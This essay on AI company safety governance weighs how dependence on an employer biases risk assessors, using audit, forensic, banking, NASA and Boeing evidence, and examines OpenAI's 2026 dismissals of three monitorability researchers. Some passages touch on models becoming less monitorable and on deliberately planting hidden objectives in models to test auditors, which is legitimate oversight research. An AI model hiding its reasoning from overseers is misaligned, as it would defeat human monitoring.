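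Both sides could be describing the same rule. "Share sensitive information only through approved procedures" becomes unclear once the company gives someone the job of talking to METR, because the job itself might count as approval or each document might need its own. An employee who guesses wrong may break the policy in good faith.

An employee and a company can differ widely on what is confidential, as a 2024 dispute at OpenAI shows. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, for leaking. He says the leak was a set of notes he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. He also says the company gave him a formal warning for sending its board a memo about weak security.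 If so, he had also misjudged what the company would let him share internally. This is only his side of the story, and OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

Vague confidentiality rules give an employer wide power to choose whom to dismiss. Suppose a safety researcher has 50 conversations with outsiders in a year, and each has a one in 50 chance of counting as a breach on the strictest reading of the rules. The chance of at least one breach is 64%. The company could therefore find grounds to dismiss almost two-thirds of the people who do this work, and it could choose which of them to investigate. If it investigated only its critics, it would still find real breaches in most cases, so proof that a critic broke a rule is weak evidence that the breach was the reason for the dismissal.

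By the same numbers, an honest employee who wants to keep the yearly risk of a breach below 5% can have only two such conversations instead of 50. Outside assessors would lose nearly all their contact with that person, even though nobody had forbidden it. If clearer rules reduced the doubtful cases to one in 1,000, the same employee could have all 50 conversations at a risk of about 5%.

Some vagueness in company rules is excusable because research produces situations that nobody foresaw. OpenAI could not have written rules in May 2026 for investigating a breach that happened in July. But the company should bear more of the consequences when a rule is unclear, because it can write rules and answer questions about them, while the employee can only guess. If a rule was unclear and the employee acted openly, a warning would protect future secrets about as well as a dismissal and would frighten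 fewer colleagues.

### Clearer rules and someone to tell

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful policy would list what employees may not share, such as model weights, working attacks on the company's systems and instructions for making a pathogen. It would also list what they are free to share, including public information and their own opinion of the risk. For everything else, it would name a person who must answer questions within a few days.

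Intelligence agencies go further and require clearance before publication. Former CIA officers must submit their manuscripts to a review board, which is supposed to remove secrets and leave criticism alone. Writers have complained for decades about slow reviews and about cuts that spare the agency embarrassment. An AI company could reduce these problems by setting a short deadline, giving written reasons for each refusal and treating a missed deadline as approval. It would also have to promise never to punish anyone for sharing cleared material. But managers learn through the clearance process who wants to speak and what they plan to say, so it works better for research papers than for warnings about those managers.

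A company could also have employees send documents to outside assessors through a system that keeps a copy and records the date and recipient. That would help the company trace leaks and help accused employees prove what they had sent. One of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. A neutral person could quickly check that claim against a complete log. The log would also identify everyone who talks to assessors, so someone outside the management chain should keep it and release entries only for a stated reason.

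All three remedies leave the company in control of what information is released. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, interprets the dismissals as a sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An inspector with full clearance would weaken that control without making secrets public.

American intelligence agencies have such inspectors. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an urgent concern about classified work can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members may see secret material. An inspector at an AI company could read any document, interview staff in confidence and take serious findings to a board committee or a regulator. This would answer much of Achiam's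 objection, because no employee would decide alone what to publish. It would also help when the evidence of danger is confidential, a case his narrower proposal leaves out.

The American system had a hard test in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they received it weeks later. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. An AI company's inspector would need protection from a chief executive who could dismiss them for the same stated reason.

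## Does dependence on an employer or client change what assessors report?

The four views on how to protect candour disagree about how much dependence on a company affects what people report about it. Supporters of separate risk teams and outside assessors think people write kinder reports about a company they depend on. The arguments for embedding safety staff in research teams, or for leaving the company in control, depend on that effect being small, or at least smaller than the benefits of closeness or secrecy. Nobody has published an experiment on this inside an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

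### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

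In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants by lottery and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to those checks earned more. The other plants kept the old system, but the colleges also checked a sample of them near the end of the experiment, without warning their auditors.

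Under the old system, the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while auditors reported about 85%, so about 29 readings in every 100 were falsely reported as legal. In the reformed group, the figure was about five in 100. If no auditor reported a violation where there was none, a reading reported as legal was false about 34% of the time under the old system and 8% of the time in the reformed group.

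The reform in Gujarat made the same auditors more truthful by changing their incentives. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and comparisons within firms showed that the share of readings reported as legal was 18 percentage points lower at plants that had not hired the firm. An AI company worried about soft risk assessments may likewise get more candid ones by changing its assessors' incentives, without looking for more principled staff.

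About six months after the last audits, emissions at the plants with reformed audits were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, the ones whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off as punishment. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Part of the estimated reduction is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

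The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got the whole package. The lottery stopped plants from dropping an auditor they disliked, and the central fund stopped them from withholding payment. The higher fee covered the cost of real measurements and gave auditors more to lose, while the repeat visits made lies easier to catch. Duflo and colleagues have some indirect evidence on two of these parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors with a recently checked reading became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

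They also argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could undermine a generous fee with a side payment, and if plants did the hiring, even an auditor who faced checks would profit from a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat evidence therefore offers little support for paying an AI company's assessors from a separate budget and changing nothing else. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced anything like the random repeat checks.

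The experiment lasted only two years, and the checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. It also took place in a system that regulators, auditors and plants all considered unreliable. A more serious difference from AI risk assessment is that a second engineer can usually remeasure a plant's pollution, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a model is deceiving its developers by measuring it again. The Gujarat result therefore applies better to tests with checkable answers, such as how many hacking exercises a model completes, than to the overall judgement that a risk is low.

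### Court experts who were given a side

The auditors in Gujarat probably knew that many of their figures were false. In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues tested whether taking a side also affects people who are trying to be accurate.

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two standard tools for assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score real cases for pay. The 108 who returned each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, and everyone scored the same files. Only four people guessed that the case was invented.

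In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts on the 40-point Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, a gap that ordinary measurement error would produce less than 3% of the time. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, puts the largest effect in the experiment at 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than about 80% of the defence's experts would.

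The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the experts earned $400 and that the lawyers hinted at more paid work. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the influence of money from that of feeling part of a team. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. This is worrying for AI risk assessments, because deciding whether a model might have hidden aims takes far more judgement than scoring either checklist. Specific tests with thresholds fixed in advance should leave less room for bias, although the Static-99 results suggest they would not remove it.

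The experts were also poor judges of their own bias. When Murrie's team asked them who was most vulnerable to bias, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. An AI risk team's sincere belief in its own impartiality is therefore weak evidence that the team is impartial.

Court experts know that the other side will probably hire an expert too, so some may feel entitled to favor their own side a little. An AI risk team has less reason to see its work as a contest, but it also has no opposing expert to correct it, and its members may have spent years at the company and own shares in it. These conditions probably influence them at least as much as 15 minutes with a stranger influenced the court experts.

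Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assessed a child's statement about sexual abuse while working for the defence, the court or the child's lawyers. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the child's side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not help. More than half of the participants were students, and participants earned a voucher worth only five or seven euros, so they had little reason to please anyone. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier group of researchers who produced bias towards the side an assessor works for in an experiment, and another group who tried and failed.

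If the German result is right, an assessor's loyalty can affect which evidence they stress even when it does not affect their conclusion. Two AI risk teams might both write that the risk is low, but one might begin with the model's good behaviour and the other with the weakness of the tests. People who read only the conclusions would miss this difference.

Lawyers also choose experts who already agree with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that they needed an experiment because court records cannot separate the effect of this selection from the effect of being hired. Experts also choose which side to work for. Of the 206 American forensic psychologists in Neal's survey, 18 would work on death penalty cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work only for the prosecution. Those 18 opposed the death penalty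 more strongly than the psychologists who would work for any party.

Something similar probably happens at AI companies, since people who think it is reckless to build advanced AI are less likely to apply for a job building it. A new reporting line doesn't change who applied, and job security doesn't stop people from feeling loyal to their colleagues. Board control over pay and dismissal should help with the kind of dishonesty found in Gujarat, but it would do less to reduce the kind of bias Murrie found. This strengthens the case for including some assessors who have never worked for the company.

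Separating teams within a single employer may still help. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency where one team rated bundles of debt for paying clients and another monitored the ratings internally. The internal team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the teams also differed in other ways.

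### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks offer a larger comparison of this kind, because some gave their risk officers far more power than others before the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of the strength of risk management at large American banks. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives, or its board's risk committee met often and had experienced members. The 2010 draft covered the 74 largest listed banking groups, and the final version appeared in 2013.

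Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", a measure of how far a bank's shares fall on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores had lower tail risk too.

The difficulty is that a cautious chief executive may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if nobody listened to the risk officer. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that banks run by materialistic chief executives, identified by their luxury homes, cars and boats, had weaker risk management on the same index and more tail risk.

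Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address the problem by using changes in risk management at similar banks to predict changes at each bank. They reasoned that a bank may copy its rivals' governance for reasons unrelated to its own loans. They also accounted for each bank's earlier risk. These methods help, but similar banks face the same markets, so a scare that leads all of them to strengthen their risk departments might also make them lend more carefully.

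The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

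Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it. Bank risk fell after the law passed, but not because of these two requirements, as far as the researchers could tell. They suggest that some banks may have treated the rules as a nuisance, or that the new officers were not good enough to catch serious problems.

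These results can be reconciled. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether the bank had one, and a bank can obey the law just by giving someone the title. The years after 2010 were also fairly calm, and a good risk officer may make little visible difference until a crisis comes. Even so, the finding by Balasubramanyan and colleagues is a reason to doubt that appointing a chief risk officer to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice will by itself make an AI company safer.

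Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 American banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. Having a risk committee on the board made no difference. The finding fits the argument for a separate team that answers to directors, but these banks had chosen their reporting lines, so cautious management may again explain the result.

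All of the bank studies measured how banks performed, not what their risk officers reported. A risk officer who gave an honest warning would count as a failure if the chief executive ignored it, while silence at a lucky bank would count as success. Researchers also had many banks and a financial crisis to study. There are only a few leading AI companies, and comparing their risk teams in the same way would mean waiting for a catastrophe.

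### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for military images that might have shown the damage, but managers did not pursue the request.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that NASA's safety organisation was not independent in practice. The safety staff were paid by the shuttle programme they oversaw and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses, so they could either approve work they couldn't check or argue with people who nearly always had better information. They attended the important meetings during the flight but said little. Engineers who were worried about the wing had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the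 usual rule was to require proof that it was safe.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly would have mattered at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, when leaders took a server crash for an ordinary security fault. The power over waivers would matter at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the company's safety policy. Under the Columbia board's proposal, that officer could not also have an interest in the company's release dates.

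NASA's reforms were tested in June 2006, when its chief engineer and chief safety officer both put on record that the next shuttle should not launch until engineers had dealt with more of the foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle. The mission returned safely. The public knew about the objection before the launch, and both officials stayed at NASA. Their independence meant that Griffin had to take responsibility openly for overruling them. Customers and legislators have no comparable way to find out when an AI company's executives overrule its risk team.

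An accident board knows the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. NASA's safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme during many flights that landed safely, so the case can't show how much their dependence raised the risk. It is more useful for showing how a lack of money and data can silence people without anyone threatening them.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

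Boeing offers the closest comparison to an AI risk team, because outsiders rely on the judgement of its employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, does not have enough staff to check every part of a design, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf while Boeing still pays them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees authorized to act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The committee also found that several of these employees knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a Boeing test pilot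 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated wrongly in a simulator.

The FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing in August 2020. It alleged that managers at the company's South Carolina plant had pressured or interfered with employees who were doing the agency's work.

Boeing later reorganised so that these employees had more distance from the managers whose projects they checked. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reviewed the new arrangement. It found less opportunity for interference, but concluded that the company could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings it used to decide whom to furlough. This suggests that the mixed design for embedded AI assessors, in which someone outside the research team sets their pay, would also have to cover layoffs and protect against interference by the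 company as a whole.

The survey measured perceived pressure, so it doesn't show how often anyone changed a finding, and it had no comparison group. People who had felt pressure may also have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to. Many of the Boeing employees may still have felt pressure even though they had formal authority from a regulator and detailed standards to point to. AI risk teams mostly lack both, so assessors who work to their own company's rules probably have less protection against pressure.

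### AI research that companies edited or withheld

Accounts from inside AI companies are more directly relevant but harder to check. Some of the best documented come from Google in 2020. In December of that year, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for research on sensitive topics, including face analysis and content recommendation systems. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing such work. A senior manager who reviewed a paper on recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The report appeared three weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, left in a dispute over another paper.

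Two months later Reuters described an internal email from Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who had helped show that language models can leak private text from their training data. According to the email, company lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to remove references to Google's own technology. Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the tone. It said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately, which had led to a thorough edit. The company also promised clearer procedures for reviewing sensitive research.

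The dispute is unusually informative because both sides agree that lawyers edited the text. A lawyer might reasonably object to a word like "breach", which can have a legal meaning, but "concerns" is harder to fault as legally inaccurate. The reported changes made the paper less alarming without making it false.

WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left that September. He wrote in a farewell message that his team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had also left.

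OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had argued internally that the company should act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI could have widened its research and still been reluctant to publish bad news. But no suppressed paper has become public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld sound work or turned down weak work.

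Miles Brundage had described the same problem more mildly a year earlier, when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write the company's own rules, but that they had become too restrictive for him. He also thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He was not accusing anyone of misconduct, so he had less reason to exaggerate.

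Time pressure can have a similar effect even if nobody edits the findings, because a hurried team has to skip tests. Fortune reported that OpenAI staff got nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

The Google and OpenAI economics disputes concerned research papers, not risk assessments. Executives have more reason to interfere with a risk assessment, because an unfavourable one can delay a launch, while an unflattering paper may embarrass the company. But more people now read risk assessments critically, including METR's reviewers, who noticed that Anthropic had left examples of weak monitoring out of its public report. Companies also publish findings that hurt them, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. The known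 cases come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to leave or talk to journalists, so they can't show how common the problem is.

### A study inside AI companies

A better answer would require an experiment in which somebody knows what an honest report should contain. Researchers can already train a deliberate flaw into a model. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, they gave a model a hidden objective, and three of the four teams that investigated it identified the objective.

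Several companies could mix models like this with the ordinary ones their risk teams examine. In a random half of the assessments, the executive responsible for the launch would read and comment on the draft first. In the other half, the draft would go straight to a board committee or an outside body, which would also control the final text and the assessors' appraisals. Staff would know that some models contained planted flaws but not which ones, just as the auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their readings.

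The researchers would need to record both what assessors noticed and what they reported. If they also randomly assigned assessors to work inside or outside research teams, they could test whether closeness helps people notice problems and whether distance helps people report them.

An experiment comparing the usual arrangement with an independent one might not need to be very large. Suppose assessors left 29% of the flaws they noticed out of their final reports under the usual arrangement and 5% under the independent one, roughly the rates of false reporting in Gujarat. About 40 flaws in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If independence reduced the figure only from 29% to 17%, the experiment would need about 190 in each group. The numbers needed in practice would be higher, because findings from the same team are not statistically independent. One company might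 struggle to supply that many flaws, which is a good reason for several to take part.

Assessors who know about the experiment would probably be more careful than usual, so the results might understate the problem. Deceiving them, as Murrie's team deceived the court experts, would avoid this but could do lasting damage. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that even if the team ran an honest follow-up, "nobody's going to believe it." A staged launch could likewise make safety staff doubt whether later launches are real, and those who already wonder whether their employer is watching them should not be given another reason for distrust.

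A cheaper study would require each risk team to deposit its first draft with an outside body before any manager saw it. Independent readers with access to the evidence could then compare that draft with the final version, without knowing which was which, and judge which described the danger more accurately. If the final versions were consistently milder and less accurate, the companies' editing would be at fault. But this method would miss anything the assessors left out of the first draft. The forensic experiment suggests they may not know they are leaving anything out, so the planted flaws would still be necessary.

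## Have AI companies dismissed staff for candid safety work?

Dismissals are more likely to become public than edited papers or skipped tests. Between 2020 and 2026, at least seven people lost their jobs at Google or OpenAI after warning about AI or security, opposing a product or working closely with outside safety researchers. Google says one of the seven resigned. Neither company accepts that it punished anyone for raising concerns.

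### How to tell retaliation from discipline

To call a dismissal retaliation is to claim that the company would have kept the same person, after the same conduct, if that person had stayed quiet. Nobody can observe this directly, so outsiders have to work from six kinds of evidence:

1. **The candid act.** Did the person raise a concern, write an unwelcome finding or help an outside assessor?
2. **Knowledge.** Did the people who decided on the dismissal know about it?
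3. **Timing.** How soon afterwards did the dismissal come, and what else happened in between?
4. **The stated reason.** Did the company give a specific reason at the time, and has it kept to it?
5. **Treatment of others.** What happened to quieter employees who did the same thing?
6. **Documents.** Do emails, logs or written warnings support either side?

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose an observer initially thinks retaliation and ordinary discipline are equally likely. The dismissal came soon after a public criticism, which is perhaps 1.2 times as likely if the company was retaliating as it is under ordinary discipline. The company also put nothing in writing, which is perhaps 1.5 times as likely if it was retaliating. Together, these two facts raise the odds of retaliation to 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 64%.

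Then records emerge of how the company treated employees who broke the same rule but had not raised safety concerns. If it dismissed them too, and that is five times as likely under ordinary discipline as under retaliation, the chance of retaliation falls to 26%. If it only warned them, and that is five times as likely under retaliation, the chance rises to 90%. These numbers are invented, but outsiders usually have only the earlier evidence, because the records are in the company's personnel files.

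It also matters whether a claim is one side's allegation, the other side's admission, or a court's finding. No court has ruled on any of the seven cases. In June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and its parent company SpaceX. A court may examine evidence of this kind in that suit, but for now the complaint contains only Kim's allegations.

### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

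OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping AI models monitorable, which mostly means making sure that people can tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works.

Their open letter describes their jobs. Korbak had looked into why OpenAI's Astra models had become less monitorable, and he was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested whether models had the aims their developers intended, and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Korbak and colleagues report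 that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term.

They had also been outspoken in public. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned that speeding towards AI that improves itself was dangerous.

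All three therefore meet the first two parts of the test. Each had done candid safety work, and OpenAI knew this because it had assigned much of the work and the posts were public.

The timing is much less helpful, because any dismissal of a safety researcher that autumn would have come soon after some controversy about safety. The dismissals came three weeks after Balesni's post, but also within weeks of the article in The Information about Astra's design, which OpenAI regarded as a possible leak. In the same month Sam Altman promised to let outside assessors into the company, and on 30 September the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

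Critics judged the dismissals quickly. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) appeared on 1 October, the day of the dismissals and a week before the three published their letter. It quotes a campaigner who contrasts Altman's calls to slow AI down with his company "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The complaint may prove fair, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known that at the time.

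OpenAI's account has been consistent but vague. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and The Straits Times reports that this included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. On 9 October the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News. OpenAI then told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator.

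These statements are consistent. OpenAI has not kept changing its reason, which would have raised the suspicion that none of its reasons was real. But it has not publicly identified any document, date or recipient, so nobody outside the company can check the reason it gave.

### What each of them answered

The three received different explanations, and their answers are easier to judge separately.

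Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said or when, that it gave no other reason, and that "nothing was put in writing". He says that talking to METR was his job and that he made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

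OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for METR, so it must object to a particular message or the way it was sent, rather than to the contact itself. METR presumably has copies of much of the correspondence, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.

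In this answer he concedes that he shared something, so the dispute is about whether the edited versions were still sensitive. OpenAI's directors can check his account unusually directly, because some of them took part in the discussions. His dismissal would be hard to defend as ordinary discipline if they knew what he was sharing and approved, but OpenAI would have a much better case if he shared more than they knew about.

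Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own, with nothing to show whose they were. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to end her access.

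Her account would be the easiest of the three to check. There should be a record of her first request to IT, a log of when she opened the message, and her note to the executive a few minutes later. If all three exist, it is hard to see why this incident alone would get someone fired. OpenAI says there was more than one breach, which may be its answer to this, but it has not said publicly what the others were.

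Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours inside OpenAI about a shared "board-level memo". They say nobody at the company raised the memo with them, so they could not respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption. If that's right, coworkers may be judging them on an accusation that OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI and the two researchers, Korbak and Balesni, may disagree about less than their public statements suggest. OpenAI's first statement linked the dismissals partly to an outside evaluator, and both men say the company gave their outside contacts as the reason. If so, both sides agree that these contacts led to the dismissals. They disagree about whether the contacts were mishandling of information, as OpenAI says, or safety work that the company had asked for or supported, as the researchers say. Reading the messages would probably settle this better than any evidence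 about what executives felt.

### Phones and disappearing messages

Later in October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported how OpenAI had carried out its investigation. The newspaper described the three as campaigners for keeping the workings of AI systems visible, as does Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's security team called each of them into a meeting in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

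OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Its security team found that at least some of them had been messaging him using disappearing messages. All three deny breaking any rules.

The company already knew Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach that summer. Staff who worked on the investigation had very likely been in touch with him. But access to the records of a breach does not include access to the design of a new model, and a company would have good reason to object if someone had sent him that design.

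The deleted messages are weaker evidence of a leak than they sound. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a given researcher had leaked something, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent researchers use disappearing messages with outside contacts. Finding the setting switched on would raise the chance of a leak only to about 14%. If just 10% of innocent researchers used it, the chance would rise to 50%. The strength of the evidence depends on how common the setting is among people who do this work, and many people who care about privacy turn it on for all their chats.

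OpenAI might have had a rule against using disappearing messages for company business. Many firms that expect lawsuits or investigations have one, because they have to keep records. Using them would then have been a breach whatever the messages said, though a fairly small one unless the company had warned people about it. OpenAI now can't use the text of deleted messages to prove a leak, and the researchers can't use it to show that they were innocent.

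The public also doesn't know how OpenAI chose whose phones to look at. People whose jobs involve talking to outsiders are obvious suspects after a leak, so an honest investigation might well have started with these three, but a company that wanted to get rid of them would have started with them too. It would help to know whether the engineers and executives who knew about Astra's design also had to unlock their phones.

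### OpenAI agrees with the people it dismissed

The letter ends by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor, and reaffirm that staff may talk openly with outside safety researchers, with clear rules on how.

In an internal memo, an unnamed OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told NPR that it had shared the memo with staff on 7 October, before the three posted anything on social media.

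This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since a company that objected to the researchers' views might have attacked those as well as their conduct. But agreeing required almost nothing of OpenAI at the time. Its next actions are better evidence, because they test the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors much narrower access.

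The first fear has not come true, since METR was among the organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. OpenAI's rule on unapproved contact between its staff and Apollo gives the second more support. The rule is clear, which is part of what the researchers asked for, but it falls far short of the openness they wanted.

OpenAI's agreement with the second recommendation, on monitorability, is harder to reconcile with its products. Free Press Journal reports that Astra's design is said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to people, and the letter refers to a drop in monitorability in Astra models. OpenAI may sincerely want to reverse this, but its agreement will not mean much if it continues to build models that people find harder to monitor.

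### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there is independent oversight. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November.

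In several questions, the lawmakers ask for the missing evidence, including what the three shared, with whom, and why it was serious enough for dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. It would have been useful to ask whether anyone who handled information in the same way without speaking out had kept their job.

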